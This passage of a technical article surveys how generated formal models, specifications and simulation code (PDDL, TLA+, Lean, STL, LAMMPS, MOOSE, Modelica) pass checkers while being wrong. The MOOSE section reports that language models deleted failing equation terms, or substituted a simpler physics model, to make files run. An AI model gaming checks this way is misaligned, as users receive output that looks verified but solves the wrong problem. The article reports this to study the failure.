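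The clearest case with a late-2026 model comes from pure mathematics. GPT-5.6 Sol worked for eight days without a break to formalize *An equidistribution conjecture for quotient-closed and submodule-closed subcategories* (2026). On the second day, the work revealed gaps in two of the paper's arguments that several AI reviews had missed, and the model repaired them. Someone later compared the finished Lean text with the manuscript and found that two branches of the main theorem still relied on assumptions that the paper doesn't make, although everything had compiled. As in the textbook problem about two connected masses, part of the conclusion had moved into the assumptions. The project removed the extra assumptions over the following day.

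Another obstacle is that physics libraries have far fewer ready-made definitions than mathematics libraries. *AutoformBench* (Arnal, Rammal and colleagues, 2026) gave frontier models 341 advanced mathematical results to prove, with statements that mathematicians had written and audited. The models' success depended less on the area of mathematics than on whether they could build the missing definitions and lemmas. A model that formalizes physics has to write more of its own definitions, and the type checker has no independent definitions to compare them with.

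## Generated planning models and system specifications

Engineers write many models of actions, software and machines in languages whose tools check less than Lean's do. A language model can more easily get a file accepted in these languages, so acceptance is weaker evidence that the file describes the right thing.

### Types and preconditions in a planning model

A *planner* is a program that searches for a sequence of actions leading from an initial state to a goal. Many planners read the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), which splits a task into two files. The domain file describes the possible actions and is a small world model. The problem file lists the objects, the initial state and the goal.

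A state is a set of facts, such as "car a is on segment s1". Each fact applies a *predicate*, here `at`, to some objects. An action has *preconditions*, the facts that must hold before it can happen, and *effects*, the facts that it adds or deletes. If a state *s* satisfies the preconditions, the next state is (*s* − deleted facts) ∪ added facts. For cars on a road divided into segments, a domain could contain:

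```lisp
(:types car segment)
(:predicates (at ?c - car ?s - segment)
             (next ?s ?t - segment)
             (clear ?s - segment))
(:action drive
  :parameters (?c - car ?from ?to - segment)
  :precondition (and (at ?c ?from) (next ?from ?to) (clear ?to))
  :effect (and (at ?c ?to) (not (at ?c ?from))
               (clear ?from) (not (clear ?to))))
```

Question marks introduce variables, and the word after a hyphen is the type.

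Suppose a language model writes the first effect as `(at ?to ?c)`. The predicate's first argument must be a car, but `?to` is a segment, so a validator that checks types rejects the action. However, types are optional in PDDL, and without them the file is legal. The action then deletes a moving car's old position and adds a meaningless fact. Every car that moves loses its position, so a search for collisions would find none.

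Now suppose the model gets the effects right but leaves out the precondition `(clear ?to)`. Every remaining argument has the right type, so the validator accepts the action. For example, car a is on s1 and car b is on s2 of a one-way road that ends at s3, and the goal is to bring a to s3. The correct domain has no plan for this, because b can only stay in the way or move to s3. With the faulty action, a reaches s3 in two moves by driving through b. A plan checker accepts this plan because it tests each move against the same faulty action. The final state also lists s2 as clear, although b is still there.

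### Planning problems that have a solution but are wrong

*Planetarium* (Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues, 2024) measured how often generated problem files describe the intended task. Its benchmark pairs 145,918 problem files with English descriptions in three standard domains: stacking blocks, a robot carrying balls between rooms, and robots painting floor tiles. The language model receives a description and the domain file and writes the problem file.

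The evaluation first parses the file, then looks for a plan that solves it, and then tests whether it poses the same problem as the reference. The last test can't just compare the text, because two files can state the same goal differently. With two blocks, the goal "b1 is on b2" already implies that b2 is on the table, that b1 has nothing on top and that the robot's hand is empty, so a file that lists all four facts has the same goal as a file that lists only the first. The algorithm therefore adds every implied fact to both goals, turns each file into a graph of objects and facts, and checks whether the graphs match apart from the objects' names. Zuo and colleagues prove that the algorithm is correct under their definition of equivalence. It takes about 12 milliseconds per file.

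Of GPT-4o's files, 96.1% parsed and 94.4% had a solution, but only 24.8% were correct. About three quarters of the solvable files therefore described the wrong problem. Fine-tuning helped somewhat, raising the open model Gemma 2 27B to 34.2% correct, the highest score in the study.

Types account for part of the gap. The benchmark's versions of the blocks and balls domains have no types, but the models kept adding object types, probably because they had seen typed versions in training. Scores rose sharply when the evaluation ignored the types. Some of the failures were therefore false rejects that a program could have fixed by deleting the types.

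The equivalence test is valid only if both files share one set of actions, so it can't be used to check a generated domain file, where a missing precondition would be.

GPT-4o is now an old model, and a later experiment with newer models and a different language found a smaller gap. *SysMoBench* (Cheng, Tang and colleagues, 2025) repeated a published test in which language models describe small tasks, such as river-crossing puzzles, in PAT, a language for modelling concurrent processes. With a loop that repaired errors, 84.6% of Claude Sonnet 4's PAT models compiled and 80.8% passed in full. For GPT-5 the figures were 84.6% and 69.2%. Passing this test isn't the same as matching a reference problem, so the results aren't directly comparable with GPT-4o's.

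### Types as invariants in TLA+

TLA+ is a specification language that companies such as Amazon and Microsoft use for concurrent and distributed systems. A TLA+ model has variables, a condition on their initial values, and actions that describe how they may change. The language has no types, so a variable can hold a number in one state and a string in the next. A syntax checker called SANY checks the grammar and whether each name is defined. A *model checker* called TLC then searches the states that the model can reach for one that breaks a stated property.

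Authors usually write the types themselves, as a property that should hold in every state. This one describes a *spinlock*, a lock that a waiting thread keeps trying to take:

```tla
TypeOK == /\ lock \in BOOLEAN
          /\ pc \in [Threads -> {"idle", "spinning", "locked"}]
```

The first line restricts the lock to true or false, and the second restricts each thread to one of three conditions. TLC tests `TypeOK` only if the author asks for it, and only in the states it visits. Apalache, another model checker for TLA+, has a separate type checker that checks the text before Apalache explores any states. It reads type annotations from comments and infers the remaining types.

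The two methods catch different mistakes. Suppose the action that releases the lock sets `lock` to `"free"` instead of `FALSE`. SANY accepts this. Apalache's type checker reports it immediately, while TLC detects it only if its search reaches a release.

Suppose instead that the action that takes the lock sets the thread's condition to `"lockd"`. Both spellings are strings, so the type checker accepts either, but `TypeOK` fails in the first state where the misspelling appears. Without `TypeOK`, the mistake could hide a serious fault. The main safety property of a lock is that at most one thread holds it, and a modeller writes this by counting the threads marked `"locked"`. The misspelling leaves no threads marked that way, so the property would hold even if the lock admitted every thread at once.

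### SysMoBench, stage by stage

Cheng and colleagues asked models to write TLA+ for eleven real systems, given the source code. The smaller ones include a spinlock from the operating system Asterinas (213 lines). Among the larger ones is the code in Etcd, a distributed database, that implements Raft, a protocol by which several servers agree on a shared log (2,159 lines). The evaluation has four stages:

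1. **Syntax.** SANY checks the whole model. A model that fails can still earn up to half marks for actions that are valid individually, but it goes no further.
2. **Running.** TLC explores the model. The score is the share of actions that it reached without an error.
3. **Conformance.** The team adds logging to the real system, runs it, and tests whether the model allows the recorded sequence of events. The score is the share of the code's actions that match.
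4. **Invariants.** TLC tests properties that the real system should have, such as the rule that only one thread holds the lock. The score is the share that hold.

Each language model had five attempts, each with up to three rounds of repair, and the best result counted. One method gave the model the source code and a list of what to include. Another translated the code statement by statement and then assembled the parts. The table gives some of the scores in percent.

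| System | Model and method | Syntax | Running | Conformance | Invariants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spinlock | Claude Sonnet 4, from source | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Spinlock | GPT-5, from source | 100 | 100 | 80 | 100 |
| Etcd Raft | Claude Sonnet 4, from source | 100 | 25 | 7.7 | 69.2 |
| Etcd Raft | GPT-5, from source | 47.9 | – | – | – |
| Etcd Raft | Claude Sonnet 4, by statement | 100 | 66.7 | 15.4 | 92.3 |
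| Distributed queue | Claude Sonnet 4, by statement | 100 | 100 | 0 | 100 |

In the last row, the model of the queue is valid TLA+, every action runs, and every required property holds, but none of the real system's actions match it. Someone who had only the model and its specification would have had no reason to doubt the model. The other three language models got the same four scores on this system with the same method.

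The invariant scores overstate the quality of models in which little happens. Claude's first model of Etcd Raft satisfied 69.2% of the properties, although TLC had reached only a quarter of its actions. Across the benchmark, models violated 8.3% of the *safety* properties, which forbid something bad, and 41.9% of the *liveness* properties, which require that something eventually happens. Cheng and colleagues take this as a sign of weak reasoning about time, and they trace many of the liveness failures to wrong assumptions about which actions must eventually occur. Incomplete models would produce the same pattern, since a system that does nothing violates no safety properties.

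None of the four stages is a type check. Mistakes such as comparing values of incompatible types or applying set operations to records appeared as TLC errors in the running stage. A static type check between the first two stages could report them earlier and would also cover actions that TLC never reaches.

Cheng and colleagues used a language model to match the names in each generated model with those in the logs and the required properties. They inspected the matches and found them correct, and reference models with altered names got perfect scores. Some flawed models were still useful, since generated models reproduced known bugs in five of the systems. The study used language models from 2025, and newer ones probably make fewer syntax errors.

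Familiarity with the language mattered a great deal. All four language models failed the syntax check when asked to model the spinlock in PAT, though they did well on PAT puzzles. In Alloy, a modelling language whose basic types the author has to declare, only GPT-5 produced a file that passed the syntax check, and that file failed when run. The models often referred to types they had never declared, such as `Time`.

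### Specifications that are too weak or too strong

A specification for a single function usually consists of a *precondition*, which the inputs must satisfy, and a *postcondition*, which relates the output to the inputs. *VERINA* (Ye, Yan and colleagues, 2025) compares generated conditions with reference ones for 189 programming tasks in Lean. One task is to remove the element at position *k* from a list. Positions start at 0, so the reference precondition is `k < s.size`, where `s.size` is the length of the list.

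A model might incorrectly write the bound on *k* as `k < s.size - 1` or `k < s.size + 1`, and Lean accepts both. For the list [1, 2, 3, 4, 5], the first bound excludes *k* = 4, the valid index of the last element. The specification is then too weak, because a program that mishandles the last element still satisfies it. The second bound admits *k* = 5, where there is nothing to remove. The specification is then too strong, because it requires a correct result for an invalid index.

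Let *P* and *Q* be the reference precondition and postcondition, and *P*′ and *Q*′ the generated ones. Ye and colleagues call a specification *sound* if only correct programs satisfy it and *complete* if all correct programs do, which gives four conditions:

| | Sound (not too weak) | Complete (not too strong) |
|---|---|---|
| Precondition | *P* implies *P*′ | *P*′ implies *P* |
| Postcondition | *P* and *Q*′ imply *Q* | *P* and *Q* imply *Q*′ |

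The implications for the two conditions run in opposite directions because admitting more inputs makes a specification harder to satisfy, while admitting more outputs makes it easier. In the same task, a postcondition that doesn't require the elements before position *k* to stay the same fails the soundness condition, because it would accept [2, 2, 4, 5] as the result of removing the third element.

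An automatic prover first tries to prove each condition. If it fails, the evaluation tests the condition on concrete cases, typically five valid and twelve invalid per task, and generates random values for any remaining variables. A counterexample disproves the condition, but passing the tests establishes only that it "might hold". By this measure, 52.3% of the specifications written by OpenAI's o3, the best model in the study, were sound and complete. A specification that differs from the reference only on an untested input would count as correct.

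### When the reference is wrong

*CLEVER* (Thakur, Lee et al., 2025) is a stricter test with 161 programming problems. For each one, a model must write a specification and prove in Lean that it is equivalent to a hidden one written by a person, then write a program and prove that the program meets the hidden specification. The tested models solved at most one problem from start to finish.

Like the repair loops, the procedure stopped at the first specification that compiled. If that specification was wrong, the time left for the equivalence proof was wasted.

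Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026), in *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, repeated the test with coding agents based on Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5. With a simple prompt, all 161 specifications from each agent compiled, but the agents proved only 59, 49 and 34 of them, respectively, equivalent to the references. The table gives Claude's own account of what happened to its specifications.

| Outcome | Problems |
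|---|---|
| Proved equivalent to the reference | 59 |
| Reference is wrong | 66 |
| Both are defensible readings of the description | 22 |
| Claude's specification is wrong | 9 |
| Both are wrong | 1 |
| Ran out of time | 4 |

An agent's claim that a reference is wrong needs checking. In this case, GPT-5.4 and Kimi flagged most of the same references, and CLEVER's authors accepted all the findings that Sosso and colleagues sent them. After further runs, the final count was 80 wrong references out of 161. The evidence that a generated specification is defensible is weaker, because it consists of the agents' own verdicts and an inspection of Claude's work by Sosso and colleagues.

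More than half of the wrong references (48) contain slips in Lean rather than misunderstandings of the task. The most common is writing "and" where "if ... then" belongs. Take the requirement that a car brakes if there is an obstacle ahead:

```lean
def intended (obstacle brakes : Prop) : Prop := obstacle → brakes
def written  (obstacle brakes : Prop) : Prop := obstacle ∧ brakes
```

Both definitions are type-correct. The second requires an obstacle to be present at all times, so no controller can satisfy it on an empty road.

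An impossible specification also breaks CLEVER's equivalence test. The test treats two specifications as equivalent if every program that satisfies one on all inputs also satisfies the other on all inputs, so any two specifications that no program can satisfy count as equivalent. For example, `obstacle ∧ brakes` would count as equivalent to `obstacle ∧ ¬ brakes`, even though they require opposite behavior when there is an obstacle. Claude proved two such equivalences during the audit. Sosso and colleagues recommend comparing specifications on each input separately, which would tell the two braking requirements apart.

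Proving programs correct is a poor way to find these faults. Claude wrote programs and proved them correct against 34 of the wrong reference specifications, more often where the mistake had made the specification weaker. Comparing two independently written specifications found far more of them.

Under CLEVER's own rule, the agents solved up to 59 problems from start to finish, compared with one in 2025. If an agent's own defensible specification also counts, Claude solved 151 of the 157 solvable problems. Better tests won't close this gap completely, because the English descriptions are ambiguous. Most of the defensible disagreements concerned the edge of the permitted inputs, where a description may not specify what should happen.

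### Thresholds without units

Requirements for vehicles and industrial plants often concern measurements over time, such as "stay below 20 m/s for the next 10 seconds". *Signal temporal logic* (STL) is a common language for them. It adds the operators "always", "eventually" and "until" to ordinary logic, each with an interval of time. The requirement becomes

G_[0,10] (speed < 20)

where G means "always".

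*Structural-Ambiguity-Aware Translation from Natural Language to Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) defines the signals at any moment as a list of real numbers, and a basic condition as a test of whether some function of them is greater than zero. For a speed limit of 20, the function is 20 − speed, which has no place for a unit. If the source sentence meant 20 km/h and the speed signal is in metres per second, a car doing 15 m/s (54 km/h) satisfies the formula.

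The interval has the same gap. In that paper's version of STL, time advances in discrete steps. If the car records its speed ten times a second, the interval [0,10] covers one second instead of ten.

Units also affect how close a requirement appears to be to failing. Engineers often compute a margin, called *robustness*, instead of a plain yes or no, and for two requirements joined by "and" they take the smaller margin. If the car must stay below 20 m/s and at least 35 m behind the car in front, then at 19 m/s and 38 m the margins are 1 and 3, so speed is the more urgent problem. Recording the speed in km/h changes the first margin to 3.6, which makes distance seem more urgent in the same situation. A dimension checker would reject this comparison between a speed and a length.

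Tests of machine-written formulas can miss errors in units and thresholds. *SCP-NL2TL* (2026), for example, translates formulas back into English and uses an LLM judge to score their logical structure, temporal operators, time limits and overall meaning. The formulas contain placeholders such as `prop_1` instead of conditions such as speed < 20, so they leave out the thresholds. The translation expresses intervals in unnamed "time units", so intervals of 10 seconds and 10 minutes would produce the same English phrase.

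According to *ReasonSTL* (2026), most work on translating natural language into temporal logic uses symbolic conditions without physical units, numerical thresholds or time conversions. *A Tree-Shaped Tableau for Checking the Satisfiability of Signal Temporal Logic* (2025) warns that translations by language models still need careful human supervision.

Testing whether a set of requirements can all hold at once, the subject of the tableau paper, catches some unit errors by accident. Suppose a motorway has a minimum speed of 60 km/h and a maximum of 130 km/h, which is about 36 m/s. If the minimum is written in km/h and the maximum in m/s, the formulas might be speed > 60 and speed < 36, which no car can satisfy, so the test reports a contradiction. If the minimum is in m/s and the maximum in km/h, the formulas are speed > 17 and speed < 130, which can both hold, so the test misses the error.

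A more dependable remedy is to give each signal a type with a dimension. In the style of Tao's unit system for Lean, with `speed` declared as a function from times to speeds, the requirement would be

```lean
∀ t : Time, 0 ≤ t → t ≤ 10 • second → speed t < 20 • meter / second
```

Lean would reject 20 or 10 without a unit here. As with version B of the braking claim, it would still accept `kilometer / hour`, but the formula now contains a unit that a reader can compare with the source sentence.

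## Unit errors in generated simulation code

Simulation programs contain many more numbers without stated units than theorems or requirements do, and they usually produce output even when the units are wrong. A unit error can make a proof attempt fail, but a simulation that reads a speed in the wrong unit still outputs a normal-looking table of positions and temperatures.

### A timestep of 1

LAMMPS is a widely used program for *molecular dynamics*, which calculates how atoms move by working out the forces between them over many small steps of time. Its scripts have a `units` command near the top that determines the unit of nearly every later number. Two common settings are `real`, which measures time in femtoseconds (10⁻¹⁵ s), and `metal`, which measures it in picoseconds (10⁻¹² s). The same command therefore has two meanings:

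```
units real
timestep 1     # 1 femtosecond

units metal
timestep 1     # 1 picosecond
```

LAMMPS accepts both scripts and starts the simulation. An atom in aluminium at 300 K typically moves at about 300 m/s in any given direction, or 3 Å per picosecond (an ångström, Å, is 10⁻¹⁰ m), so it covers 0.003 Å in one step of the first script and 3 Å in one step of the second. Neighbouring atoms in aluminium are 2.9 Å apart, so the second script moves atoms past their neighbours in one step and the forces become meaningless. Such a run usually goes wrong visibly, with enormous energies or atoms leaving the simulated box.

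The opposite mistake is harder to notice. Suppose an author used to metal units writes `timestep 0.001` for a femtosecond and `run 500000` for 500 ps of simulated time. Under `units real`, these lines simulate only 0.5 ps, but the run finishes normally because very small steps are stable. A thermostat relaxation time of 0.1 still spans the intended 100 steps, so a check on that ratio would also pass.

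### 240 scripts from eight models

Holbrook, Verduzco and Strachan (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-generated code for domain-specific languages*, tested how often language models get such scripts right. Eight models each wrote ten scripts for three tasks:

1. Hold a small aluminium crystal at 300 K and 1 atm for 500 ps.
2. Melt a nickel crystal by heating it from 300 K to 2,500 K at 10 K per picosecond.
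3. Shoot one niobium crystal at another at 2 km/s, starting from a gap of 1.5 nm.

Each script went through four stages. First, a program removed the comments, unrolled the loops and replaced every variable with its value. A parser then checked the commands and their arguments, including whether each number was an integer or a decimal where LAMMPS requires one. Next, LAMMPS ran the script with every run cut to ten steps. If that failed, the program replaced the formula for the forces between atoms with an empty one and tried again, to see whether the formula was the only problem. Finally, experts compared the script's physical values with a checklist of targets and tolerances. For the three models released in 2026, an automatic version of the checklist replaced the experts, and nobody has verified its results.

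The table counts scripts out of 80 for each task, adding up the results that the study gives for each model.

| Task | Parsed | Ran as written | Correct as written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aluminium at rest | 76 | 61 | 58 |
| Melting nickel | 69 | 26 | 23 |
| Niobium impact | 48 | 11 | 1 |

On the first two tasks, 81 of the 87 scripts that ran were correct, so running was good evidence of correctness. It was almost no evidence on the impact task, where only one of the 11 scripts that ran was correct. That task requires the model to coordinate a geometry with several stages and unit conversions, and LAMMPS can't check whether they match the description.

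Scripts from models released in 2026 or later parsed more often than scripts from earlier models (91% versus 74%) and ran at the first attempt more often (55% versus 32%). But none of the 30 impact scripts from the newer models was correct. The only correct impact script came from GPT-5, released in August 2025.

### What the stages caught

The most common mistake was choosing the wrong variant of the force formula, which affected nearly a third of the 150 scripts from the older models. The ten-step run usually exposed this mistake, and it also exposed commands in the wrong order. GPT-5.4 repeatedly put a command that needs the simulation box before the line that creates the box. The parser caught invented commands, such as `velocity` with an `add` option, which LAMMPS doesn't have.

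Some scripts contained wrong values, such as a lattice constant (the width of a crystal's repeating cell) of 1 Å, where aluminium's is about 4 Å. Others had timesteps or relaxation times that were wrong by orders of magnitude. In the impact task, models frequently set the projectile's speed to 2000. Under `units metal`, LAMMPS reads speeds in ångströms per picosecond, so 2000 means 200 km/s. This is a hundred times the intended 2 km/s and gives the projectile ten thousand times too much kinetic energy. Holbrook and colleagues suggest that the models were using metres per second.

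A checker that sees only the script cannot tell that the 2000 is wrong, because the command requires a speed and a bare number in that position is read in the expected unit. Finding the error requires comparing the script with the sentence that contains "2 km/s", as the checklist does.

The checklist's tolerances also allow harmless differences. The first task asks for a pressure of 1 atm, but metal units measure pressure in bars, so a pressure of 1 in the script is 1.3% too low. A strict unit checker with access to the source would report this, though it hardly affects the result.

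Two features of the procedure would have made unit checking harder. The prompt told the models not to write comments, which can record units such as metres per second. The first stage then replaced variables with numbers, which would have removed names such as `speed_m_per_s` before any check could use them. A unit check should run before this stage, on scripts that may include comments.

The team also packaged the automatic stages as a tool that a model can call while it writes. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 each used this tool to write one script per task, and an expert found five of the six correct, including Opus's impact script. In the sixth, Sonnet multiplied the box size by the lattice spacing one time too many, which made the system 3.3 times too large in every direction. Converting 20 cells of 3.3 Å to 66 Å and then entering 66 where LAMMPS expects a number of cells would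 produce this error. The script passed every automatic stage, but a checker that treated cells and ångströms as different units could have rejected it.

The result of five out of six is weak evidence for the tool. The models repaired little because their first drafts already passed most of the stages, and the tool's guide contained fixes for mistakes that earlier models had made on the same three tasks.

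### Reconstructing the equation from the input file

Some simulation languages have enough structure for a program to work out what physics a file describes. MOOSE, an open-source platform, is one of them. It solves equations by the *finite element method*, which divides an object into small pieces and approximates the solution on each. A MOOSE input file lists the terms of the equation as named blocks, called *kernels*. For the temperature *T* in a steel rod, the equation is

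*ρc* ∂*T*/∂*t* − ∇·(*k*∇*T*) = 0,

where *ρ* is the density, *c* the heat capacity and *k* the thermal conductivity. The first term describes how quickly the steel warms up and the second how heat flows through it. Each has its own kernel. If a model leaves out the first kernel, MOOSE solves ∇·(*k*∇*T*) = 0, which gives only the final temperatures, and reports no error.

Song, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Simulation Runs but Solves the Wrong Physics*, use this structure to check generated files. Their program looks up each kernel in a table and records the variable it acts on, the kind of term (such as a time derivative, diffusion or a heat source) and the coefficient. It does the same for the boundary and initial conditions, and notes whether the simulation is time-dependent. Then it compares this list with a list of what the user intended.

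Each item on the intended list is a weighted checkpoint, and the *Intent Fidelity Score* is the share of the total weight that passes. A missing time derivative loses 4 points, a wrong main operator 3, a wrong type of boundary condition 2 and a wrong value 1. In a simplified count for the rod, the two terms, two boundary conditions and one conductivity value add up to 4 + 3 + 2 + 2 + 1 = 12. Without the time derivative, the score is 8/12 = 0.67. With a conductivity of 0.3 instead of 3, it is 11/12 = 0.92.

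If the score is below 0.85, the list of mismatches goes back to the model, for up to two rounds. In this example, the missing term would trigger a repair, but the tenfold error in conductivity would not.

For scoring, the intended list comes from an input file that an expert wrote. No such file is available during repair, so the language model extracts the list from the user's description. If it misreads the description, the code and the list can match because they contain the same mistake.

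### Simulations that run and solve something else

Song and colleagues tested the method on 220 tasks, ranging from simple diffusion to coupled problems in heat, mechanics and fluid flow. They compared repair based on MOOSE's error messages with repair based on the reconstructed equation. Both versions used the same program to fill in missing technical details. Percentages in the table are of all tasks, and an equation is considered right if it scores at least 0.85 against the expert's file.

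| Model | Feedback | Runs, right equation | Runs, wrong equation | Doesn't run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Error messages | 43.2 | 40.0 | 16.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Equation | 60.0 | 31.4 | 8.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | Error messages | 42.3 | 40.0 | 17.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | Equation | 56.8 | 30.0 | 13.2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | Error messages | 35.0 | 39.1 | 25.9 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | Equation | 60.0 | 27.7 | 12.3 |

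When the only feedback was error messages, about half of the simulations that ran solved the wrong equation. Feedback about the equation reduced this to about a third and got more files to run. "Ran" is defined loosely and includes any file for which MOOSE began solving before the first error or reported no error within two seconds.

One reason for the difference is that deleting a faulty block is an easy way to remove an error message. In one elasticity task, the stress terms referred to a material property that the file didn't define. When asked to fix the file, the model deleted those terms, and the score dropped from 0.61 to 0. In a separate test, DeepSeek was told to prefer a simplified file that runs if the full problem was difficult, and MOOSE accepted 16 of 20 files instead of 4. One of the accepted files replaced a two-dimensional model of carbon and heat entering steel with a one-dimensional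 model of heat alone. Like adding `.val` in Lean, these changes satisfy the checker by removing the part that could fail the check.

The score mostly fails to detect errors in values. Of 766 imperfect files that the models wrote without feedback, 12.5% had mistakes only in coefficients or material properties, and these files scored 0.94 on average. The table counts such files as correct, so it understates the share of simulations that run but are wrong. The team also simulated 30 pairs of correct and deliberately altered files. Every run converged, and some altered coefficients left the score near 1 even though the resulting fields clearly differed.

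A second score compares coefficients directly, with a tolerance of 10%. In one set of outputs, it could be applied to 176 files, 32 of which had a high structural score but wrong coefficients. DeepSeek then repaired 22 such files almost perfectly. The task was easy because its instructions listed the mismatches with the expert's file, which someone with a new problem would not have.

### Where a dimension check would help

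MOOSE input files give coefficients as bare numbers. The paper prints an example for water seeping through porous rock, with a pressure of 10⁶ at one end and 0 at the other, a permeability of 10⁻¹² and a viscosity of 10⁻³. These values make sense in SI units. Now suppose a model writes 1 for the viscosity, because water's viscosity is 1 centipoise, a common unit in engineering. Over a distance of 1 m, the flow speed is

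(10⁻¹²/10⁻³) × 10⁶ = 10⁻³ m/s

with the right viscosity and 10⁻⁶ m/s with the wrong one. But the pressure falls in the same straight line in both cases, because the viscosity multiplies the whole equation and cancels out. Anyone who judges the simulation by its pressure plot will see no difference, although the flow is a thousand times too slow.

A model could also confuse two similar kernels, `HeatConductionTimeDerivative`, which stands for *ρc* ∂*T*/∂*t*, and `TimeDerivative`, which stands for ∂*T*/∂*t* alone. The table that Song and colleagues use assigns both to the same kind of term, so a model that picks `TimeDerivative` for the steel rod passes the comparison of terms and loses at most the small weight for a coefficient. For steel, *ρc* is about 3.8 million joules per cubic metre per kelvin, so the simulated rod would warm up 3.8 million times too fast. A metre-long rod that needs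 most of a day to warm up would take a few hundredths of a second.

A dimension check would report this error. If the conductivity is in watts per metre-kelvin, the heat-flow term is in watts per cubic metre, but ∂*T*/∂*t* is in kelvin per second, and the two can't be added. The check would rightly accept `TimeDerivative` if the file used the thermal diffusivity *k*/(*ρc*) as the coefficient of the other term. But it couldn't detect a missing kernel, because the remaining equation is dimensionally consistent. The two methods therefore complement each other, and both can conveniently be applied to the reconstructed list of terms.

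### Comparing the results of a simulation

Other benchmarks check the output instead of the equation. *ModiGen* (Xiang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) does this for Modelica, a language in which engineers write a component's equations and the software works out how to solve them. Its benchmark of 126 components has four stages, in which a component must load, pass a consistency check, simulate without errors, and produce output close to that of a reference component.

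The tested models date from about 2024. GPT-4o's components passed these stages at rates of 95.6%, 50.2%, 27.4% and 24.4%, so most failures showed up before the last stage. With the full system, which retrieves library documentation and returns error messages, 44.6% simulated and 36.9% were correct. The system produced more correct components but also more incorrect ones that simulated, and the share of simulating components that were correct fell from 89% to 83%.

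The consistency check covers more than grammar. For instance, it compares the number of equations with the number of variables. One generated component had the equation *y* + *τy*′ = *μu* for its output *y*, followed by the line *y* = *y*_start to set the starting value. Modelica treats that second line as an equation that holds at all times, so the software reported two equations for one variable. The AI model then moved the line to the section for initial values.

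None of the four stages checks units, although Modelica supports them. The library's electrical connector declares its variables with types such as `SI.Current`, which some Modelica tools can use to check equations. But one of the study's training examples declares a resistor's resistance as `Real R = 1 "Resistance in Ohms"`, where the unit appears only in a description that the software ignores. Declaring the resistance as `SI.Resistance` would let a checker confirm that *R* times a current is a voltage. Models learn from such examples, so using unit types in the training material would be an easy improvement.

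The last stage also has a unit problem, because it requires the root mean square difference from the reference to be below 0.0316 whatever the unit of the output. Suppose the output is the position of the braking car, and a faulty component moves the car only half as far as it should at every moment, so that it stops after 20 m like version D. The differences reach 20 in metres, so the component fails, but they reach only 0.02 in kilometres, so it passes. Xiang and colleagues had two people inspect the outputs that passed, which should catch gross errors, but a threshold relative to the size of the signal would be better.

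Stürmer, Knack and colleagues (2026), in *Simulation Code Generation for Fluid Systems using Large Language Models*, count a simulated component as correct if its average error is at most 5% of the range of the reference signal. This relative threshold makes the result independent of units. The task was to write functions that turn a description of pipes, pumps and valves into a simulation, either in Modelica or with WNTR, a Python library for water networks. The description gives a unit with each number, and the team lists unit conversion as one of the task's three parts. For example, a pump speed of 1,500 revolutions per minute is 157 radians per second.

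The best results came from a coding agent that kept revising until a test passed, but the test checked only that the code ran. With the model Kimi K2.5, 92% of the generated Modelica functions ran, but none of the simulated components matched the reference. With WNTR, the agent matched 37.5% of components on average, with a standard deviation of 37.5 percentage points between runs. Stürmer and colleagues attribute the failures to deeper errors such as wrong components and wrong unit conversions, but don't report how many were due to units.

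A generated valve function printed in the paper shows how such an error can pass a type check. The function sets an open valve to 1.0 and a closed one to 0.0, and its default valve type is pressure-reducing. In WNTR, the setting for that type is a pressure, so 1.0 means one metre of water. The type check can miss the error because the open/closed value and the pressure are both ordinary decimal numbers in Python.

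Leaving the conversions to the model seems unnecessary when the description already contains the units. A short program could convert every number consistently before it reaches the model.

### Inferring dimensions without annotations

Most generated code has no machine-readable units, but a checker can use the way a program combines its variables to restrict what units they can have. It gives each variable an unknown list of dimension exponents and applies the arithmetic of dimensions to each line of code, treating an assignment as an equation. The resulting equations are linear in the exponents, so Gaussian elimination solves them.

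Here is a small controller that contains the mistake from version A of the braking example:

```python
def can_stop(x, v, a, dt, limit):
    v = v - a * dt
    x = x + v * dt
    d = v / (2 * a)
    return x + d <= limit
```

The first two lines of the function update the car's speed and position over a short time `dt`. The third should compute the stopping distance but lacks the square. Writing [*v*] for the exponents of `v`, the checker gets:

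| Code | Equation |
|---|---|
| `v = v - a * dt` | [*v*] = [*a*] + [*dt*] |
| `x = x + v * dt` | [*x*] = [*v*] + [*dt*] |
| `d = v / (2 * a)` | [*d*] = [*v*] − [*a*] |
| `x + d <= limit` | [*x*] = [*d*] = [*limit*] |

The first equation gives [*v*] − [*a*] = [*dt*], so the third gives [*d*] = [*dt*]. The fourth then gives [*x*] = [*dt*], and putting this into the second gives [*v*] = 0. The equations therefore have a solution in which the speed is a pure number and the position is a time. This solution is absurd but consistent, so the checker reports no conflict.

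A checker needs some outside information to detect the error. Specifying that `v` is a speed, with exponents (1, −1) for length and time, is enough because it contradicts [*v*] = 0. Specifying only that `x` is a length or only that `dt` is a time isn't enough, but specifying both is, because [*x*] = [*dt*] would then require (1, 0) = (0, 1). With the correct formula, `v * v / (2 * a)`, the third equation becomes [*d*] = 2[*v*] − [*a*], and the usual dimensions solve the whole system.

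The conflict involves all four lines, so the checker can't identify the faulty one. It might flag the comparison at the end, even though that line is correct. A model that receives this report could also remove the conflict by writing `d = v * dt`, which is a length but not the stopping distance.

Numeric constants also make unit checking difficult. The calculation above treats the 2 as a pure number. Applying the same rule to `v = 9.81 * t` gives [*v*] = [*t*] and a false alarm, because 9.81 is the acceleration due to gravity. If the checker instead allows any number to have a dimension, it can give the 2 in the faulty line whatever dimension makes the units match, and so miss the real error. Practical tools have to compromise, for example by treating small whole numbers as pure and other numbers as having unknown dimensions.

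Multiplying a speed by 3.6 may convert it from metres per second to kilometres per hour, or it may make the speed itself 3.6 times larger. The dimensions are the same in both cases, so a checker that tracks only dimensions won't detect code that changes the speed when it should only convert the units.

### Tools for robots and drones

Researchers developed tools of this kind for code written by people. Phriky, the detector behind the 2017 survey of robotics systems, takes units from the message formats that many robot programs share. For example, the standard format for speed uses metres per second, and Phriky tracks that unit through the program's calculations. Its developers reported that 87% of its high-confidence warnings were real. A successor, Phys, also uses variable names as evidence and combines the evidence probabilistically.

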